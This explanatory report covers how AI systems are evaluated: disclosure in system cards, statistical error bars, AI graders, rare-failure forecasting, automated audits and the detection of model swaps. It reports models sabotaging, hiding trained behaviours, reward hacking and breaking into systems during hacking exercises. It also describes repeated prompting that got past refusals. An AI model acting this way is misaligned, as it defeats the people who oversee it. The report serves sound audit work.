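The index covers far more than capability tests, so it gives only a rough idea of how well companies report them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) measures this more directly. It gathers public test results for language models into one format and scores how completely developers documented them. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, although even a poor test can be fully documented. The collection also leaves out results that nobody has contributed or gathered, and these may differ systematically from the results it includes.

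### How a true disclosure can mislead

A developer can report every number accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression. In an Anthropic test of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The difference can be accurately reported as a gain of 8.3 percentage points, a 10% rise in vulnerabilities found, or a 44% fall in vulnerabilities missed, and a marketing department would probably choose one of the larger figures.

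Reported scores depend on the developer's choice of benchmarks and settings. On FrontierCode, a coding test from the company Cognition, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% at medium effort and lower at higher effort. The model solved more problems correctly as effort rose, but it also made more changes outside the files a task concerned, and the grader fails any such change, even a helpful one. An outsider who ran the test at maximum effort, expecting the best result, would get a score below 63.6% and might wrongly accuse Anthropic of exaggerating. Anthropic published the scores for all effort levels and explained the drop, but a company could publish only its best score on its best benchmark without saying anything false.

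Test questions may also have been in the training data, in which case a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% (179 of 196) on 49 research-level mathematics problems, with four attempts at each. The problems came from papers that appeared in June 2026, and the model's training data runs to the same month. Anthropic says it has not checked for overlap and can't rule it out. Outsiders could get cleaner evidence by testing Fable 5.1 on problems from later months, which the test's organisers collect regularly.

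OpenAI used a biology test called Bio-Probe, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support its hypothesis. No model could have read the answers online, but 21 results make a small sample, and no outsider can repeat the test while the results stay private.

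Weak elicitation is most dangerous when a developer wants to show that a model cannot do something. A model that refuses to help design a weapon looks incapable even if it could help. Anthropic therefore did much of its biological and chemical testing on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, which still sometimes refused. Results also depend on the testers' skill. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic's own science fellows found they needed their expertise to ask questions that drew out useful answers.

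Outsiders also need to know in advance which result would count as dangerous. Anthropic sets a level of 0.80 for its two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it on both. For the more serious question of whether a model could replace rare experts in developing new weapons, the company makes a judgement based on many kinds of evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgement for Mythos 5.2 but wanted Anthropic to state what higher scores would have changed it. Without such a statement, a company can keep raising the level it counts as dangerous as its models improve, and outsiders will struggle to prove that it has done so.

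Finally, a system card describes a model that the company is releasing, but the company may be using a stronger one itself. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that its internal use of the model had not doubled the pace of its AI progress. A doubling would have crossed one of its risk thresholds. Mowshowitz objected that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so Anthropic could not exclude a doubling. He also quotes a stock-market filing from the day after the release, in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since the card covered only the effect of one model, but the filing contained the more important news, and the card did not include it.

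California's confidential summaries of internal risks fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, also discusses unreleased models.

### Secrecy and confidential reports

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Rivals could copy a training method that was expensive to develop. A detailed record of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help others do the same, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models.

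SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how private disclosure can work. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to several versions of OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before release, and asked these versions for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, after the fix.

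The versions with full safeguards had refused every request, so nobody sending the same requests to the public model would have noticed the problem. Publishing it immediately might have helped people who had found a way past the filters, but keeping it secret permanently would have left the public to take OpenAI's word that its safeguards had worked.

Confidential reports to an authority extend this arrangement beyond the testers a company invites. The EU's AI Office can compare a full model report with the public summary and ask about anything missing. This answers most of the trade-secrets argument if officials keep the material secure. It is less useful if the recipient lacks the staff to judge a biological test or rerun a coding one, and California's summaries go to an office whose main job is responding to emergencies. Buyers don't normally see these reports, so a city agency that wants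 more information than the system card contains has to get it from the seller or test the product itself.

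## How is a system measured through its inputs and outputs alone, and how certain is the result?

A black-box measurement works like an opinion poll. The tester can't try every input, so they try a sample, count the results and estimate how far the sample figure might be from the true one. The statistics are mostly simple, but AI evaluation results have largely been published without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them.

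### The steps of a measurement

Suppose a reseller promises a city agency that fewer than 2% of its chatbot's answers misstate city law. To test this promise, the agency first has to define a failure. For example, it must decide whether to count refusals, or answers that are correct but leave out an important exception. The definition can change the result a great deal. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which estimates failure rates by sending the same prompts many times, gives results under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish.

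The agency then chooses the population of inputs, meaning all the questions the result should cover. The best source is what residents really ask. Before launch there are no chatbot logs, but the agency may have years of emails and calls to its help line, and it should draw its sample from these at random. Staff who make up questions tend to pick ones they find interesting, and the chatbot may do much better or worse on those than on residents' questions.

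The agency should record the date, the product version, the language and the tools the chatbot can use, and start a new conversation for each question. The provider may still change the model partway through testing, which takes separate tests to detect. Testers may also want to turn down the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, so that the same question always gets the same answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. Lowering the temperature reduces noise but can bias the score. For example, if a model's chance of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly ranges evenly from one in three to certainty, it is right two-thirds of the time on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer and is right three-quarters of the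 time.

The agency can now send the questions, score the replies and estimate the failure rate. Its report should state the claim, the source of the questions, the settings, the number of questions and failures, and the margin of error, so that someone else can repeat the test.

### From a count to an interval

Say the agency asks 1,000 questions and the chatbot fails 14. The estimate is 1.4%, but another random sample of 1,000 would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval shows the range. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. One such method, from the statistician Edwin Wilson, uses the formula

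(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For 14 failures in 1,000 the interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.3%.

The agency can't yet tell whether the reseller has kept its promise, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% would produce 14 or fewer failures about one time in ten. If the agency asked 4,000 questions and found 56 failures, the estimate would still be 1.4%, but the interval would shrink to between 1.1% and 1.8%, and the reseller would appear to have kept its promise. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

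Many testers instead use p plus or minus 1.96 times the textbook standard error, which works badly for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in simulated tests of 100 questions. If a test finds no failures, the interval has zero width, as though the tester were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's method or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For the agency's 14 failures, these two methods give almost the same answer.

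### What zero failures proves

A tester who sees no failures in n independent queries can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Queries with no failures | The failure rate could still be | Failures this would allow in 10,000 uses |
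|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 queries with no failures, or about 47,000 if the test allows one failure. A few hundred queries may be enough to check for wrong advice about parking permits, but they prove very little about the risk of a failure that could kill people.

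### Related questions and repeated questions

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the agency's 1,000 questions are 100 questions, each worded ten ways. A chatbot that misunderstands the rule on housing vouchers will probably fail several wordings, so the tenth adds little information. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of questions, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the interval around 1.4% widens to between 0.4% and 4.4%.

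Grouping several questions around one passage increases the standard error much more on some tests than on others. Miller measured this effect for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the test provided about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

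Repeating a question makes a chatbot's estimated score less precise than asking a new one would. If the chatbot's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Repeats are still useful because they help auditors distinguish a question that the chatbot always gets wrong from one that it gets wrong one time in ten.

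An agency choosing between two chatbots should put the same questions to both. Some questions are hard for any chatbot, and comparing the results question by question removes that source of noise. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the difference in average scores has half the variance it would have if each chatbot got a separate random set of questions of the same size.

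### When the grader makes mistakes

A lawyer might need a week or more to check 1,000 answers, so testers often have another AI model do the grading. That model makes mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that medical researchers developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. In terms of failures, it is

true failure rate = (f + c − 1)/(s + c − 1),

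where f is the share of answers that the grader flags as bad, s is the share of bad answers that it catches, and c is the share of good answers that it passes.

Suppose the grader flagged the agency's 14 answers, and it catches 90% of bad answers and passes 99% of good ones. The corrected failure rate is then only 0.45%, and about ten of the 14 flags are false alarms. If the grader passed 98.6% of good answers instead, all 14 could be false alarms. The agency would need thousands of human-checked answers to tell 99% from 98.6%. When failures are rare, it is simpler for a person to read every flagged answer and a random sample of the answers the grader passed. By the 3/n rule, if 300 sampled answers contain no failures, up to 1% of the answers the grader passes could still be failures.

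The correction is more useful when failures are common. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If it marks 30% of a model's answers as correct, the corrected score is zero. With a very large test, about 200 human-labelled examples would be enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

An agency comparing two chatbots needs human-checked answers from both, because a grader may be better at judging one model's answers than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) rated graders by s + c − 1, which is zero for a grader that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Reusing one set of human labels for both produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

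Some rules are harder to grade than others. Alamdari and colleagues tested AI graders on rules about the order of events, such as a requirement that a company eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. The graders became less accurate as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. They did better when they only identified the events and a separate program checked the order using formal logic. With this method, even small models matched or beat leading models that graded on their own.

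### Why a capability test gives only a lower bound

The agency wants to know how often its chatbot fails in ordinary use. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack has a harder problem, because an attacker won't ask once in ordinary words and then give up. Since a failed test may only mean that the tester asked badly, the best score so far is a lower bound on what the model can do. (Even that holds only if the successes are real. Lucky guesses, memorised answers and a lenient grader can all push a score above the model's true ability.)

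Testers can raise the lower bound on a model's capability through better elicitation, which includes writing clearer instructions, showing worked examples, supplying tools, letting the model reason for longer, or trying again. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 92% of the time. Repeated attempts are more useful to someone who can recognise a success. A hacker can tell when a break-in has worked, but a novice with 50 recipes for a pathogen can't tell which is right. A capability report should therefore give both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts.

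Repetition can also get past refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that sending a model the same request often enough could produce useful instructions for making dangerous substances, even when the model nearly always refused.

Testers can get some idea of how far a score understates what a model can do by increasing their effort in stages. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the model can probably do more. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but the testers may simply have run out of ideas. More effort can also lower a score, as happened with Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode. Some of the strongest methods, such as training the model further on the task, are unavailable to testers who can only send it questions.

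### Finding and forecasting rare failures

Random sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Under the 3/n rule, ruling out such a rate would take three billion queries.

One alternative is targeted search, in which people or programs keep changing a prompt until the system fails. This does not measure the failure rate, because nobody knows how often ordinary users would send that prompt. Jones and colleagues note that the search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common failures by trying the wrong prompts.

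One method forecasts rare failures from a small test. For each question, it estimates an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the bad behaviour. For example, a question with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would get, on average, one set of dangerous instructions for every 9,999 refusals. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so the method predicts how high those probabilities will go as the number of questions grows.

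The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions. In an invented example, the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in questions, the worst question in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460 and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60, so a system that looked safe in the small test would fail regularly for someone.

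Jones and colleagues asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions for making 19 chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast how likely the models were to give such instructions in response to the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

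These are good results for such small tests, but an outsider would struggle to reproduce most of them. The main experiments used the probabilities of particular words, which black-box access doesn't provide. A smaller experiment used only replies, at least 100 per question, and was right 75% of the time when predicting whether the worst question would succeed in more than half of attempts. At 100 replies each, a test of 1,000 questions takes 100,000 queries. The method also assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did, but attackers change their approach when one fails. Nobody has checked the forecasts against a deployment more than about a thousand times the size of the test.

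Newer methods need fewer queries but more access to the model. In importance sampling, testers draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of failure that the original is prone to. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal activity, which outsiders can't see.

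### AI agents that carry out audits

An audit for deception or sabotage needs long, realistic conversations, and people can write and read only so many of these. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free program that automates most of the work. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, for example a financial adviser who discovers that the firm is about to favour risky investments. An "auditor" model then talks to the target model, playing the users and inventing the tools and files. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. In its first trial, Petri ran 111 scenarios on 14 leading models and found several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

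Petri's scores depend on how many of the researchers' chosen scenarios could provoke a given behaviour, so they don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores to compare models, but it found slight signs that some judge models favour models from their own family, which could bias those comparisons.

Researchers have tested how much such agents miss by giving them models with known faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and made ten guesses. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that show up in everyday replies, such as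 flattery and self-promotion.

When the agent could also read Petri's transcripts from its standard scenarios, its success rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with chat alone. It detected a model's habit of deferring to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17, but detected a hidden concern for animal welfare less often, with 37 detections compared with 60. The best method reached 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied passages of raw text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Many commercial products don't allow this. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and it largely disappeared on models that had learned it from examples and had the toughest training against confessing.

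Stronger agents would probably do better now, but ten guesses is a generous allowance. Every model in the test also had something to find, so the test could not measure false alarms.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated audit using Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios, but on its own it exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

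The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and almost always flagged it in its notes on individual transcripts. But the evidence disappeared when the program averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts, because even the harmless models behaved erratically. Readers of an automated audit should therefore ask for the worst transcripts as well as the average scores. The test was also an easy one, since the saboteurs made no effort to hide what they were doing.

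These methods faced a harder test when Claude broke into systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. The auditing agents can run thousands of conversations, but people still have to think of most of the situations to test.

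### Does the test resemble real use?

A measurement is valid if it measures what the tester claims it does, and a large sample can't make an invalid test valid. Suppose 90% of residents' questions to the chatbot concern permits and opening hours, and it fails 0.5% of these. The other 10% concern housing law, and it fails 9.5% of those. The overall failure rate is 1.4%. An auditor who asked equal numbers of both kinds would measure 5%. With 30,000 questions, the interval around that figure would be very narrow, but the figure would still overstate how often the chatbot misleads residents. The mix of questions can also change after the test. If a new law raised the share of housing questions to 30%, the failure rate would rise to 3.2% without any change in the chatbot.

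Tests of AI agents have the same problem, and it is worse because nobody knows the right mix of situations to test. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and ran each model through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. With samples of that size, the difference between the two newer models could easily be chance, but the gap between them and Mythos 5 is far too large for that. The percentages are of little use as forecasts, however, because the auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use.

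Making a test more realistic helps, but a lower score afterwards could mean that the test has become weaker. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised many of the scenarios. After these changes, Claude models mentioned about half as often that they might be in a test. Some models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. A likely reason is that they no longer noticed the temptations, which now came later and among more routine material.

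In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and introduced an add-on that runs audits with the instructions and software a model would have in real use. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme had tried something similar in audits for reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score. Anthropic reported that using real instructions, tools and code raised the audits' win rate in realism comparisons from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the artificial setting had apparently not distorted the main result in this case.

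Jones and colleagues tested for power-seeking with multiple-choice questions, and caution that a model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended work. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as tests move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

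The problem is easier to manage for a question-answering chatbot. If the agency records its test results by topic, it can compare its sample with usage logs once residents start using the product, and reweight the failure rate to match the topics they ask about. It will need new questions only for topics that the first sample missed or barely covered.

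## Is the system that was tested the one that users get?

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. If a city agency tests its chatbot in March and residents use it in June, the developer, the hosting company and the reseller could each have changed it in between without changing the product's name.

### What can change behind the same name

Developers update their models. In *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, Panin (2026) recounts how Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Its accuracy on prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version added formatting. The code may have been no worse, but a product that fed it straight into another program would have stopped working.

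Hosting companies can compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which saves memory and computing time but changes the answers slightly. They can also send some requests to a smaller or older model. They may do this for profit, or to move requests to a less busy model when the requested one is overloaded (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

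The company that builds a product can change the instructions and settings around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its programming tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It also tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Finally, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. None of these changes affected the API, so an auditor who tested the same models there would not have found these problems.

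Providers can also miss their own faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine adjustment on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it investigated after users complained. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so an auditor would have learned little more about how common the error was from 50 questions in one conversation than from a single question.

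Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic planned to have Claude Fable 5 give slightly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models. Anthropic announced this in the model's system card, which said users would not see when it happened. After a day of protests, Anthropic switched to openly passing such requests to a weaker model.

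Resellers have the simplest motive for swapping models, because they can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) from three of the popular resellers. Eleven failed a check of whether their answers resembled the advertised model's. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as support for substitution, not proof, and don't extend their findings to the other 14 services.

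### Why providers don't give notice

Anthropic's reasons for the Claude Code changes were speed, cost and helping customers stay within their usage limits. It denies ever reducing quality because of demand, and it told users about the new effort setting in an in-product message. Panin reports a consolidated class action in California alleging that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid plans between March and May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such episodes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power, and notes that OpenAI faced similar complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 and denied having changed it significantly.

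A provider can reasonably leave some changes unannounced. Large providers change their software constantly, and customers wouldn't notice most of the changes. A company that has just blocked a way round its safeguards may not want to explain how. Neither reason applies to a new default that makes answers worse, or to a fault that the provider hasn't found.

Complaints alone are poor evidence of decline. During the Claude Code dispute, some users pointed to falling benchmark scores. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the earlier and later scores came from different sets of tasks, and that scores on the shared tasks had changed little. Even on identical tasks, users would have needed a way to tell a real change from chance.

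### A test of two hypotheses

For a prompt x, let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference system gives the answer y, and Q(y | x) the probability that the suspect endpoint does. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same for every prompt the auditor cares about, and the alternative is that they differ for at least one. The auditor sees only answers sampled from P and Q, not the probabilities themselves.

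Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a practical test. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference, z and z′ are two answers from the suspect, E is an average, and k measures how alike two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues mainly used a k that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If both systems are the same, answers are as alike across the two sets as within them, so the distance is zero.

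Suppose the reference answers yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and the suspect answers yes 60% of the time. Two reference answers then match 68% of the time, two suspect answers match 52% of the time, and a reference answer matches a suspect answer 56% of the time. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

Two samples from the same model would also differ a little, so the auditor has to know how large a distance chance can produce. In a permutation test, the auditor mixes the two sets of answers, divides them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and calculates the distance again. After 1,000 such shuffles, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis if fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one. (Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh samples from the reference model for this step, but shuffling gave the same trends.)

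With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the reference themselves. Eleven endpoints differed from the published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned of the research before publication.

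A different distribution isn't necessarily worse. On coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between distributions correlated only moderately with the gap in accuracy.

### From distances to fingerprints

In 2025 Cai and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could get past existing tests. Asking a model what it is doesn't work, because a hidden instruction can give it another name, and models rarely know their own size. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than chance at distinguishing compressed models from the originals. The MMD test detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, much less often than Gao and colleagues had reported, so its power seems to depend a lot on the model and set-up. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, its detection rate fell to about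 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

In *KBF* (Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint), Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that identifies a model by its answers about obscure numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge. They ask the official model each question, then ask again with different wording or settings, and keep only the questions that always get the same answer. The answer doesn't have to be right, and a consistent wrong answer, such as 43 metres for a village church tower that is really 47, is especially useful because few other models will make the same mistake.

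Next, they ask the official model the surviving questions again and count how often its answers contradict the recorded ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, this happened on 4.3% of 681 questions. To be cautious, they assume the true rate could be as high as the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, about 6.4%. Finally, they ask the suspect endpoint the same questions and flag it if a true rate of 6.4% would produce that many mismatches less than 5% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the threshold is a mismatch rate of roughly 8%.

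Fang and colleagues tested 16 models against one another and caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price range. They had no false alarms in 16 trials with the correct model, or in 28 further trials with a newer set of models in September. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 7% after 44 clean trials, which matters if an honest company could lose its contract over an alarm. An audit cost at most $0.24 for the original models and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Writing the questions costs about another $7 for six leading models, but auditors can reuse them.

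KBF is also less likely to raise an alarm when an endpoint serves the right model with different settings. The researchers ran five models under six set-ups, with different role instructions, temperatures and background documents. The MMD test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials in which the endpoint served the right model, and KBF in none. Those 29 alarms were correct in the sense that the settings had changed the distribution of answers, but an auditor who wants to know whether a reseller has swapped the model has to allow for such changes.

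Fang and colleagues audited real resellers and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the seven were advertised as serving Claude models, which are expensive. One endpoint sold as Opus 4.6 gave mismatches on 47.9% of the questions.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an even cheaper test, which asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. It works because models pick some options more often than others. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, detected complete substitution very reliably among 16 models, and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models for which they calculated prices. However, changed settings could cause a false alarm, and a reseller could easily spot someone asking for a random colour 50 times.

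### When only some requests go elsewhere

A careful cheat would substitute only part of the traffic. Suppose a share p of requests goes to another model, whose answers have the distribution R. The suspect's distribution is then

Q = (1 − p)P + pR, so Q − P = p(R − P).

The gap that the auditor is looking for is proportional to p, while the random noise in a sample of n answers is proportional to 1/√n. To keep the gap equally visible above the noise, n has to grow as 1/p², so if the share halves, the auditor needs about four times as many queries. Halving the share also cuts the MMD to a quarter, because it is a squared distance. If the suspect in the yes-or-no example sent only half its requests to the substitute, it would answer yes 70% of the time and the distance would fall from 0.08 to 0.02.

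For a test that counts mismatches, let a be the mismatch rate of the genuine model, b that of the substitute, and q = a + p(b − a) that of the mixture. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = 1.645² × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(q(1 − q)))² / (p²(b − a)²).

If a is 5% and b is 40%, this gives:

| Share of requests substituted | Expected mismatches | Questions needed, roughly |
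|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 40 |
| 25% | 13.8% | 110 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 550 |
| 5% | 6.8% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 5.4% | 43,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor knows *a* exactly, so real audits need more questions. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests. Detecting it would have taken about 67,000 questions, even if the wrong servers had behaved as differently as this hypothetical substitute. In the worst hour, about 240 questions would have been enough on the same assumption.

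The auditor needs far fewer questions if a single answer can reveal the substitute. Suppose the genuine model never makes a certain mistake and the substitute makes it 40% of the time. One such mistake shows that the substitute answered, so the auditor needs only about 3/(0.4p) questions, or 750 when p is 1%. As p shrinks, this number grows as 1/p instead of 1/p².

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, comes closer to this. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how unlikely that model would be to produce each of the suspect system's answers. Legitimate changes in settings, such as a higher temperature, tend to make the whole batch more or less likely, so the method first adjusts for that. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and compares the count with what the genuine model produces under many legitimate settings.

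With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. On 26 real endpoints that appeared to be serving the advertised model, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The MMD test, adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate settings, never detected a 10% substitution in these comparisons. But *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution with the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, when the test used ordinary settings and longer replies, even with 400 requests. The method also requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on Claude or GPT.

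KBF doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it is less sensitive. In simulations with two rounds of questions, 15% to 34% of requests had to go to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar class, before KBF reached a 95% detection rate.

### What the answers can't settle

Miao and colleagues concede that a black-box test can't show whether a difference comes from another model, a search tool or some other change in how the provider serves the model. This limitation matters a great deal if a city agency wants to accuse the reseller of fraud, but little if it only wants correct answers.

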